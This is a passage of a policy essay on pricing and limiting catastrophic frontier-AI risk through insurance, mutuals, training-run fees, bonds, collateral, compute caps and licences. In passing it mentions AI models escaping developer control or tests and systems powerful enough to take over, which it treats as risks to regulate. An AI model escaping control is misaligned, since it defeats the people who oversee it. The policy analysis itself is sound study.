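Trout (2025) argues that, once moral hazard is taken into account, insurance can lower total harm compared with liability alone only if two conditions hold. Something else, such as a lack of money, a race or overconfidence, must already be making companies careless, and the insurer must be able and willing to correct it. Trout thinks this is less likely for small accidents and for harm to customers, because customers already punish companies for those. Insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that affect outsiders.

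Competition can discourage an insurer from making the effort, because rivals can use the safety research it pays for, and customers can leave if it imposes strict conditions. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks other policies usually exclude. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires one. A developer could not satisfy that requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it alone owns and that covers only it, because the developer would still bear its own losses.

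History offers some support for the idea that insurers can reduce the risks they cover. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the mutual fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick and helped to improve firefighting. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

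The nuclear industry is Trout's main example. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies with a monopoly on liability cover for reactors, sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators. A separate mutual insurer, which covers the operators' own property, requires them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute also inspects plants. When one utility's top executives ignored its warnings, it shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' removal.

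It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance. The institute was founded after Three Mile Island, when operators feared public anger and tougher regulation, and in that episode it needed the regulator's attention to get its way. The evidence shows that insurers and mutuals can work well alongside a strong regulator, but not that they could replace one.

However, Trout cites critics who found that insurers in other industries had failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information. Some researchers also doubt that insurers could ever price the risks of frontier AI, because cyber insurance is still immature after two decades.

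Hiding information could be a serious problem for AI. David Sacks, who is on the White House's new AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed in September. He said that if staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the company's executives for personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

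### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposed such a mutual for frontier AI. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. At least two of the three authors have a professional interest in the idea. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and Trout is a research fellow there, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

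Suppose six developers agree to contribute $100 billion each if any of them causes a disaster. A member that released the 5% version of the invented project would expect to pay only $5 billion of the claims, so it would release that version if left alone. But the other five would together expect to pay $25 billion. Making the member spend $10 billion on safety to reach the 1% version would cut their expected payments by $20 billion, so they would have reason to insist. They would not insist on another $30 billion of spending, which would save them only $4.5 billion, so in this example the mutual would not push its members beyond the 1% version.

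A mutual would also ease the race between developers, because a condition that applies to every member slows all of them down. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes a related plan in which the law would make AI companies share liability, giving them a reason to watch one another and perhaps form mutuals. It notes that many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals, although they compete fiercely. Law firms can spread many separate lawsuits among themselves, but a single AI catastrophe could ruin every member of a six-company mutual.

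If the law required insurance and only the mutual could provide it, its members could keep a new competitor out by refusing to cover it. They might also set lenient standards, since they would have to meet those standards themselves. A regulator would probably have to approve the membership rules and check the standards, which would return to the government some of the work that insurance is meant to spare it.

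### Pricing disasters before they happen

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests a way to give insurers some of the data they lack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had little basis for pricing terrorism cover. A 2002 law required many of them to offer it to businesses, and in return the government promised to pay most of the losses above a threshold. The government recovers much of that money afterwards through surcharges on premiums.

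Since 2016 the US Treasury has also asked insurers to estimate what they and the government would have to pay after hypothetical attacks, and since 2017 all but the smallest insurers have had to take part. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, about 15 times the Price-Anderson cap. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

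Carpenter and colleagues want a similar annual exercise for AI disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a more theoretical paper, argues that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't imagined, and tend to expect only the kinds they have already seen. Writing detailed scenarios would broaden the range of disasters they consider, and might suggest precautions that governments could take straight away.

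The exercise would mostly improve estimates of H, the size of the harm. Insurers would estimate the cost of a disaster but not its probability, and a charge for expected harm needs both. In an AI version, the government would have to ask about everyone's losses, because an insurer that had excluded AI from its policies could truthfully answer that the disaster would cost it nothing. The exercise still seems well worth a few million dollars, because any scheme for pricing AI risk would need such estimates, as would a government deciding what to ban.

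### Could strict liability hurt the people it protects?

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, thinks insurance weakens the case for strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If AI companies have to pay for every injury their products cause, they will buy liability insurance and raise their prices to cover the premiums, so customers will pay twice to insure the same injuries.

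Suppose strict liability added $150 million a year to what customers pay for a group of AI products, and injured customers received $100 million of that in compensation. The other $50 million would go to lawyers and insurers. If health insurance had already been paying most of the medical bills, the compensation would be worth less to customers than it cost them. Strict liability would leave them better off only if it made the products safe enough to make up the difference. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents, since negligence by an AI developer is hard to prove, but he argues that the extra cost of insurance could outweigh that benefit.

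Geistfeld's argument is a strong objection to strict liability for everyday accidents, where most victims are customers and the safety gains may be small. It applies much less to a catastrophe, because most victims would be people who had never paid the higher prices, and their own insurers might fail along with everyone else's. The safety gains could also be very large. In the invented project, spending $10 billion on safety removes $400 billion of expected harm, which is probably far more than lawyers and insurers would cost. The argument is therefore a reason to limit compulsory insurance to catastrophic harm, as Trout proposes, and to leave ordinary injuries to negligence and the insurance people already have.

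## Fees, bonds and collateral paid before any harm

A government could avoid most of the difficulties of lawsuits by collecting money from the developer before anything goes wrong. It would have the money even if a victim, like Hugging Face, didn't want to sue, if nobody could show which model helped to start a pandemic, or if the disaster left no court to order payment. But the government would have to estimate the damage in advance, whereas a court can assess it afterwards.

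The developer could pay a fee, which it would not get back, or post a bond, a deposit it would get back if no harm followed. It could also use a catastrophe bond, for which outside investors put up the money. They earn interest for taking the risk and lose what they lent if a specified event occurs.

If the invented project has a 1% chance of causing the harm, a $100 billion fee and a $10 trillion bond would cost the developer the same on average, ignoring the cost of raising the money. The government has to know both the probability and the size of the harm to set the fee, but only the size to set the bond, because the developer will multiply that by its own estimate of the probability. The drawback of the bond is that it is a hundred times larger than the fee.

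### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program for the risks that private insurers could never cover, including extinction. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. The developer would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would take over its liability for the disasters the programme covers. Nobody could claim on this insurance after extinction, so for that risk the fee is a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to outsiders. The fee resembles the one for virus laboratories, but Trout explains in more detail how to set it.

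The fee would depend on "effective compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the developer's methods. A company that learned to train an equally capable model with half as many operations would therefore pay the same fee. Trout gives little reason for choosing this measure beyond comparing it with the policies under which AI companies promise stricter safeguards for more capable models. One attraction is that a government can find out how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

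Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower them. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault, as would Jones's tax on chips. Trout also mentions individual fees, which could reflect each developer's safeguards, but his sample survey question covers only how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute.

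### How experts would set the fee

A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would get the probabilities by surveying experts, including the developers, perhaps once a year. Trout expects this to be cheaper than relying on inspections. It would also let a developer reveal how dangerous it thinks its models are without handing over technical secrets.

Developers would gain from giving low estimates, and the agency couldn't easily catch them, since a disaster with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen. Trout would therefore pay experts for their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the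 group predicted on average that only 10% would, those 30% earn a reward even though most experts disagree with them.

This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so they expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common. But the method works only if each expert believes most of the others are honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

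He also suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that they affect only its rivals' fees. If developers agreed to protect one another with low estimates, each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. This makes low estimates less likely, but it could encourage developers to exaggerate the risk of their rivals' models.

The method also rewards sincere answers rather than correct ones, so if nearly all the experts share the same mistake, the survey will reproduce it. Some experts may also care much more about stopping or continuing AI than about the payment. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

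### Where the money would go

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more money to projects that had more contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million, whereas it adds nothing if a single developer gives $100 million.

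The formula is meant to correct for the fact that each developer benefits from safety research that others pay for. But a company could easily cheat by secretly splitting its $100 million among four contributors to collect the extra $300 million, so Trout says the scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion.

Money spent on research is not available for victims. Even if the government saved the entire $100 billion fee in the 1% version, it would cover only a hundredth of the harm from a $10 trillion disaster. The fee works mainly as a deterrent, and taxpayers would have to pay most of the compensation.

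### When estimates differ a thousandfold

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the agency asks three equally qualified experts how likely it is. They answer 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The fee depends on how the agency combines these estimates.

| Estimate used | Probability | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01% | $1bn |
| Geometric mean | 0.46% | $46bn |
| Median | 1% | $100bn |
| Ordinary average | 3.67% | $367bn |
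| Highest | 10% | $1,000bn |

A developer that would earn $50 billion before paying the fee would go ahead if the agency used the lowest estimate or the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product). It would stop if the agency used any of the other methods. Trout doesn't specify which one to use.

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct choice, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. But one extreme answer can change it a lot. If the most worried expert said 50% instead of 10%, the fee would rise from $367 billion to $1.7 trillion. The median would not change, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it ignores how worried that expert is. The agency could give more weight to experts who are good at predicting things it can check, such as how many AI agents will escape from tests in the next year, but skill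 at predicting small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes.

Suppose the agency bases the fee on risk estimates that are wrong by the same factor for every version of the invented project. The developer would still choose the 0.1% version if the estimates were between a third of the true risk and twice the true risk. If they were below a third, it would release the 1% version, and below a fortieth, the 5% version. If they were more than twice the true risk, it would abandon the project. The highest acceptable estimate is therefore six times the lowest, while the three experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

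With the $140 billion subsidy described earlier, the developer would still release the 0.1% version if the agency overestimated the risk by a factor of up to 16. The subsidy would not help with underestimates, which can do more damage in this example. Compared with releasing the safest version, abandoning the project leaves society $150 billion worse off, and releasing the 5% version leaves it $450 billion worse off. The agency therefore has a reason to prefer estimates that are somewhat too high.

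### Bonds for unknown damage

Environmental economists faced a similar problem with new technologies. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, points out that an activity without precedent has no record for calculating probabilities, so the only evidence comes from research done before the activity starts. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) add that attempts to make polluters pay had met difficulties over "how much" they should pay and "when".

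Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed an assurance bond. A firm would pay directly for the damage it was known to cause. It would also deposit, in an interest-bearing account, a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. It would get the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the damage had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise, the money would pay for repairs and compensate the victims.

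The public would no longer have to prove that the activity was dangerous, and the firm would have a reason to fund research that could show it was safe. This is attractive for AI because developers have better access to their models than anyone else. But it is unclear what would count as proof. A year without a disaster is very little evidence of safety, since even the 5% version would have a 95% chance of getting through its first year if all its risk fell in that year. A model also remains dangerous for as long as it is in use or a thief has a copy of its weights, so the government might never know when to return the money.

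A bond also deters only up to its amount, just as a lawsuit deters only up to what the developer owns. A developer with no other assets would have to post a bond of about $3.3 trillion before it would choose the 0.1% version.

If a developer posts a bond with its own money, it may have no more to lose than before, because a disaster could have bankrupted it anyway. The bond still helps because the developer can't spend the money on chips or lose it to other creditors, and the government can keep it even if no victim could win a lawsuit.

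Tying up so much money is expensive. If the developer posted a $3.3 trillion bond for a year, it would expect to forfeit $3.3 billion on the 0.1% version and would earn $20 billion before that loss. It would therefore lose money if financing the bond cost more than about 0.5% of the bond's value, net of interest received. Soon after the 1990 proposal, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy noted in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* that researchers had done little systematic work on the limitations of such bonds.

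### The record of bonds for oil and gas wells

American law has long required companies that drill for oil and gas on federal land to post a bond before drilling. The companies must plug their wells and restore the land afterwards, and the government uses the bond to pay for this work if they go bankrupt or abandon the wells. This is a much simpler problem than catastrophic AI risk, because the damage is almost certain and engineers know roughly what it costs to repair, yet the bonds have still been far too small.

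GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the government held bonds averaging $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than ten years earlier. Of the bonds the auditors could link to wells, 84% were probably too small to clean up all the wells they covered. By 2023 the average was $3,873, about 5% of the estimated clean-up cost of $71,000 per well, according to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste. Offshore, the government held about $3.5 billion in bonds in June 2023, against clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*.

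The onshore bonds were small because most companies posted only the legal minimum, which the government had not raised since the 1950s and 1960s. A company could cover all its wells in a state with one $25,000 bond, which came to $250 per well if it had 100 wells.

A company with no other assets to lose would save about $67,000 by abandoning a typical well and forfeiting $3,873. According to Petroleum News, the auditors warned that companies may have no incentive to clean up promptly if their bonds are smaller than the clean-up cost. Between July 2017 and April 2019, officials identified 89 new abandoned wells that the government would have to deal with. Most companies have other reasons to clean up, however. Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concludes that, despite their flaws, they significantly improve deterrence and cost recovery on the whole.

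In 2024 the government raised the minimum bond for all of a company's wells in a state to $500,000. That is enough to clean up about seven wells at the average cost, but the average statewide bond covers about 66. In June 2026 the Trump administration proposed going back to the old minimum. The proposal, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), argues that high bonds "tie up significant amounts of capital in an unproductive capacity" and discourage drilling. It adds that officials can still demand larger bonds from risky companies, but they already had that power when most bonds stayed at the minimum. The bureau has also given companies until June 2027 to meet the 2024 requirement, according to its *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

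The administration wants to relax the offshore rules as well. A 2024 rule would have required about $6.9 billion in additional bonds, most of it from small businesses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule*. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) proposes changes that the bureau estimates would relieve companies of about $6.2 billion in such bonding requirements.

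Drilling companies have reason to lobby for small bonds because they bear the cost immediately, while taxpayers may not pay for an abandoned well until decades later. AI developers would have the same reason, and could more easily argue that the danger was exaggerated because nobody could point to thousands of past catastrophes.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond could raise money from investors worldwide, so the developer wouldn't have to tie up its own. Suppose a law required a developer to raise $10 billion this way for a year. The money would sit in a separate legal entity, out of the developer's reach. If the developer released the 1% version, investors would want at least $100 million in extra interest to cover the chance of losing everything, and for the 5% version at least $500 million. Investors who misjudged the risk would lose their own money, so the interest rate they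 demanded might be a better guide to the probability than a survey.

But in a disaster, the investors lose the money they put up, and the developer does not. A catastrophe bond therefore makes the developer safer only through the interest rate, just as insurance works only through the premium and the insurer's conditions. In this example, no one would spend $10 billion on safety to save $400 million.

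The bond's interest rate would also be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Investors would have no use for their money if humanity went extinct, whether they had bought the bond or kept their savings in a bank, so they would have no reason to demand extra interest for that risk. The bond could therefore look safe even if its buyers thought extinction was likely.

### Collateral in a race

In a race, developers may release dangerous models even if they would suffer from a disaster themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each player loses D.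 If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other player expects

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Each player wants to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each player $5 trillion. Each player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth about $10 billion. A player with no rival would wait until the prize was worth about $61 billion, because it would count its own expected loss. If it also counted the other player's loss, it would wait for $111 billion. Tan calls the range between $10 billion and $61 billion the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though it expects to lose.

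This result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting might mean that nobody deployed, the risk of disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the model with a RAND study of the period before a race starts, in which both sides can agree to hold back if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of going first.

Tan proposes making the leader post collateral that only the leader can lose. The collateral has to be 2D, the combined loss of both players, for the leader to wait as long as society would want. That is $10 trillion in the example, the same as full strict liability with guaranteed payment. Tan admits that this is "impossible in practice" because no company or government could afford it, and thinks collateral is better suited to severe disasters that people would survive.

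Tan also argues that smaller collateral would still help, but it might help very little. If the leader would forfeit $200 billion in a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, the smallest prize for which it would deploy would rise only from about $10 billion to $12 billion.

Collateral also doesn't remove the winner-takes-all prize, so Tan suggests combining it with an agreement to share the prize. Without any collateral, the leader in the example would wait as long as society would want only if it had agreed to give its rival about 45% of the prize.

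### Would any of this deter extinction?

Collateral that a developer forfeits only after extinction would not deter it, because the developer would have no use for the money by then. Tan therefore proposes taking the collateral from anyone who deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

This changes the calculation more than the paper suggests, because Tan's figure of 2D assumes that the leader loses its collateral only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing it, the collateral could be as small as the expected harm. In the example that is $100 billion, which Anthropic could pay from the cash it reported in October 2026. Such a rule could deter a developer from risking extinction, since the penalty would come before the disaster.

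But a developer with a certificate would get its money back and pay nothing for the risk that remained, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the tests behind the certificate. Tan argues that developers can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a rule that makes them prevent survivable disasters will also reduce the risk of unsurvivable ones. This is plausible if the same faults would cause both, but less convincing if a developer can pass the tests by fixing faults that show up in small accidents and leaving those that would appear only when a system was powerful enough to take over.

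A fee can charge for the risk of extinction because the developer pays it beforehand, when the money can still be used. But the fee would depend on an unmeasured probability as much as Weil's punitive damages do. The developer of the invented project would abandon every version if the government put the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would hardly notice the fee if the government put it at one in a billion.

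## When to forbid or cap an activity instead of pricing it

A government may do better to limit an activity directly, with a ban, a cap or a licence requirement, if it can't estimate the risk or if nobody could pay for it. Economists and lawyers have studied the choice between limits and prices for half a century, mostly for pollution and ordinary accidents.

### Who knows the risk, and who would pay for it

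*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than any public authority does, which favours liability. But overconfident developers misjudge what they know, and fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for dangers.

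The next two factors favour regulation. In the hypothetical project, a developer would need about $3.3 trillion at stake before strict liability led it to choose the safest version. It might also never face a lawsuit if nobody could trace a pathogen to its model, or if no courts survived the disaster.

Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government could oversee those companies without a massive increase in staff and expertise.

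Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical lawsuits, and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Catastrophic AI risk resembles these hazards on every factor he considers except knowledge of the risks.

A government can also use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that this is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risk, and under liability alone, injurers who can't pay or may escape a lawsuit have too little reason to take care.

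In the invented project, suppose a regulator knows about the $10 billion safety method but not the $40 billion one, and requires the first. A developer with $200 billion to lose then releases the 1% version instead of the 5% version, and society gains $90 billion instead of losing $300 billion. Liability doesn't lead this developer to do more than the rule requires, but it would lead a developer with $4 trillion to lose to choose the 0.1% version.

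### A harm that jumps at a threshold

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed when limiting an activity works better than pricing it. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result either way. The choice matters because the regulator has to set the rule before it knows what compliance will cost.

Suppose a factory discharges waste into a river. The regulator thinks discharging the 100th tonne each day is worth $1,000 to the factory, and that each further tonne is worth $10 less than the one before. It could be wrong by $200 in either direction. The regulator can set a limit of 100 tonnes a day or a tax of $1,000 a tonne.

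If every tonne does $1,000 of harm, the tax is better than a limit. When the waste is worth $200 a tonne more to the factory than the regulator thought, the factory pays the tax on 120 tonnes, and the extra 20 are worth more than the harm they do. When the waste is worth $200 a tonne less, the factory cuts back to 80. A limit would keep the factory at 100 tonnes in both cases, costing society $2,000 each time.

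Now suppose the river can absorb 100 tonnes harmlessly, but any more kills the fish, a loss of $100,000. The limit always saves the fish. Under the tax, the factory kills them when it discharges 120 tonnes, and gains only $22,000 from the extra waste. When it discharges 80 tonnes, it gives up $18,000 of value for no benefit to the river. A higher tax could protect the fish in both cases, but it would make the factory cut harmless discharges even further.

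Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the factory's costs, C″ is how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne rises, and B″ is how fast the benefit of cutting one more tonne changes. It is zero when every tonne does the same harm, and negative when the benefit falls as the river gets cleaner. In the first case, σ is $200, C″ is $10 and B″ is zero, so Δ is $2,000. A limit becomes better than a price when the benefit of another cut falls faster than its cost rises, and near a threshold that benefit changes very fast.

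AI may have thresholds like this. A slightly more capable model might be the first that could guide a novice through making a pathogen or escape its developer's control. If a government knew how much computing power it took to train such a model, a cap just below that amount would work better than a fee per unit of computing power.

But nobody knows where such thresholds are, which weakens the argument for a cap. If the river's threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 tonnes, each extra tonne in that range would add a 1% chance of losing $100,000. That is an expected harm of $1,000 a tonne, the same as in the first case, so the tax would again be better.

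Other parts of Weitzman's analysis favour limits for AI. A price leads the companies that can cut back most cheaply to do most of the cutting, but this advantage matters little if there are only a few companies with similar technology. Weitzman also shows that limits do better when restraint is most expensive in the same cases where it is most needed. If the most profitable models are also the most dangerous, their developers are the most willing to pay a fee and go ahead. And if the regulator is unsure how steeply costs and harms rise, a badly chosen price can lead to much worse mistakes than a limit.

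Weitzman compares a limit with a single fixed price, though, and acknowledges that a regulator could use a schedule of prices instead. If the factory had to pay $100,000 for killing the fish, and knew where the threshold was, it would stop at 100 tonnes, as it would under the limit. This works only if the factory can pay. If it had only $50,000 to lose, it would sometimes exceed the threshold, because doing so could be worth as much as $72,000. A sharp threshold is therefore an argument against a flat fee on computing power or a tax on chips, but it counts against strict liability only when the developer can't pay for the harm.

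### When a mistake can't be undone

A company can usually release a product, learn from the first accidents and withdraw it if necessary. This doesn't work if the first accident may be a catastrophe. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, the possibility of irreversible harm favours adopting a new technology more slowly.

Waiting can be worth a lot even when a project looks worthwhile today. The 1% risk of the invented project's second version might be the average of a nine in ten chance that the model is harmless and a one in ten chance that it has a 10% risk of disaster. If the developer releases it now, society gains $90 billion on average. Suppose a year of research would reveal whether the model is harmless, but the delay would cost $20 billion in benefits. Society would gain $170 billion if the model proved harmless and nothing if it proved dangerous, since the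 developer would then abandon it. The average gain from waiting would be $153 billion, which is more than the gain from releasing now.

A developer that had to pay for the full expected harm would also wait. But it might not wait if it could pay for only a small part of the harm, or if it expected a rival to release a similar model first. In those cases, a temporary ban covering all developers could work better than a price.

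### Do people have to consent to the risk?

Calculations like these assume that one group may endanger another if the total gains are large enough. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to, such as a house or an uninjured body.

Under a property rule, nobody can take an entitlement without the owner's agreement. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it by paying an amount the state sets, even if the owner would have demanded more. Under a rule of inalienability, the owner can't sell it even if he wants to. A house is protected by a property rule against a neighbour, but only by a liability rule against a government that wants the land for a road.

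A property rule against AI risk would require the consent of everyone whom a release might harm. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the difficulty with a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their land at $8 million in total and the townspeople would pay $10 million, but the sale may still fail because each owner can hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference. If eight billion people each had a veto over a release, a single refusal would stop it. Giving everyone at risk a veto would also stop people from driving, so the law normally protects people from accidents with a liability rule.

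Calabresi and Melamed add that when nobody is sure whether an activity's benefits exceed its costs, the costs should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the two. This supports charging AI developers. But Calabresi and Melamed also describe two situations in which the state should forbid a transaction instead of pricing it.

In the first, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the sale would harm many neighbours. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm, but if no polluter would pay so high a tax, calculating it is a waste of effort. A charge for extinction may also be too high for any developer to pay. At the value used earlier, the developer of the invented project could release the 0.1% version only if the chance of extinction were below 1 in 4 million. As long as no developer could show this, a ban would have the same effect as the charge, without a dispute over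 the exact probability.

In the second situation, the harm has no acceptable objective measure. Calabresi and Melamed's examples include people's distress that someone else has sold himself into slavery or sold a kidney. The state must either ignore that distress or forbid the sale. Some objections to gambling with humanity's survival may be of this kind, since a person can object to the gamble at any price. But governments do put a value on small risks of death, so the objection is stronger for extinction than for an ordinary fatal accident.

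People can also consent through a legislature. Licensing would let their representatives decide whether to accept a risk, although people in other countries would still have no say. Common Dreams complains that the public bears the catastrophic risk of AI "without ever having been asked", and compensation alone wouldn't answer that complaint.

### Is tort law the main tool or a stopgap?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) considered what tort law could do before and after governments set up regulation. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms, keep up with the technology or restrain irrational developers. Weil, who disagrees with them, reads them as arguing that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

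Weil wants liability to be the main tool, with others filling the gaps it leaves. He argues that legislatures could write strict liability and his form of punitive damages into law, so that developers would know the rules before the first big case. He also argues that compulsory insurance would deal with irrational developers by giving the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in their decisions.

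Weil's main argument is that a regulator has to judge a model before its release, while a jury judges it after it has failed in a particular way and can learn something about the risk from that failure. Regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and a developer that expected to pay for harm would already follow most of the good rules. Rules can spread established safety practices, but Weil thinks they do little to make companies look for new ones.

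He contrasts AI with nuclear power. Regulators knew how to make reactors safe, even if their rules almost entirely stifled the industry. He writes that no rules for AI could guarantee safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability.

If regulators don't know how to make a model safe, that is a good argument against a detailed rulebook but a weaker one against a temporary ban, because they can still require someone to show that the model is safe before its release. If developers don't know how to make it safe either, full liability would also stop the release.

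Weil accepts that regulation may have to address some risks that liability doesn't. Companies may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability also doesn't cover some indirect harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so Weil thinks governments may need to regulate the publication of models directly.

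In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan makes a stronger case for regulation. He calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects because it can discourage developers from looking for dangers, and says that government institutions or neutral experts urgently need the power to investigate and reduce the risks before they cause harm.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because compulsory insurance would work much like a licence granted by an insurer instead of a public body. But no insurer now offers anything close to enough cover for a catastrophe, so for the largest risks, either a public body or the developer has to decide whether the activity goes ahead.

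### What a limit could look like

The table compares some rules for the hypothetical project. The developer has $200 billion to lose and is strictly liable under every rule except the fee, which it pays before release. The last column shows what happens if nobody has invented the $40 billion safety method yet.

| Rule | Value to society if the $40bn method exists | Value to society if it doesn't |
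|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | −$300bn | −$300bn |
| Licence requiring the $10bn method | +$90bn | +$90bn |
| Moratorium until the risk is 0.1% | +$150bn | $0 |
| Permanent ban | $0 | $0 |
| Fee equal to the expected harm | +$150bn | $0 |

A moratorium that ends when a developer meets a safety standard works as well here as the fee. It also gives the developer a stronger reason to look for the safer method, which would be worth almost $20 billion to the developer under the moratorium and $10 billion under the fee. However, the moratorium gives this developer almost no reason to reduce the risk below 0.1%. The moratorium also requires someone who can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, which is as hard as setting the fee.

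**A cap on training compute** would avoid that problem because a government can measure compute. Common Dreams points out that a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and that frontier training needs huge data centres, so inspectors would know where to look.

But computing power is an unreliable guide to danger. Ball wrote in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, two years later a developer could train an equally capable model with 4% of the computing power. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would affect smaller and smaller companies. Ball adds that many existing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to training after the main run. He would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole, including their internal models and security, than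 individual models.

A licence could depend on more than size. Common Dreams proposes that Congress require a federal licence for frontier developers to offer shares to the public, and for companies that are already public to do frontier work. Licensed developers would need independent testing before deployment, as well as insurance and compensation funds proportional to the harm they could plausibly cause. The government could also pause training or deployment, even if the developer, like Anthropic, had committed to pay for computing power it would no longer use.

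**A court-ordered pause** would let developers act unless the government persuaded a judge to stop them. Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in financial damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

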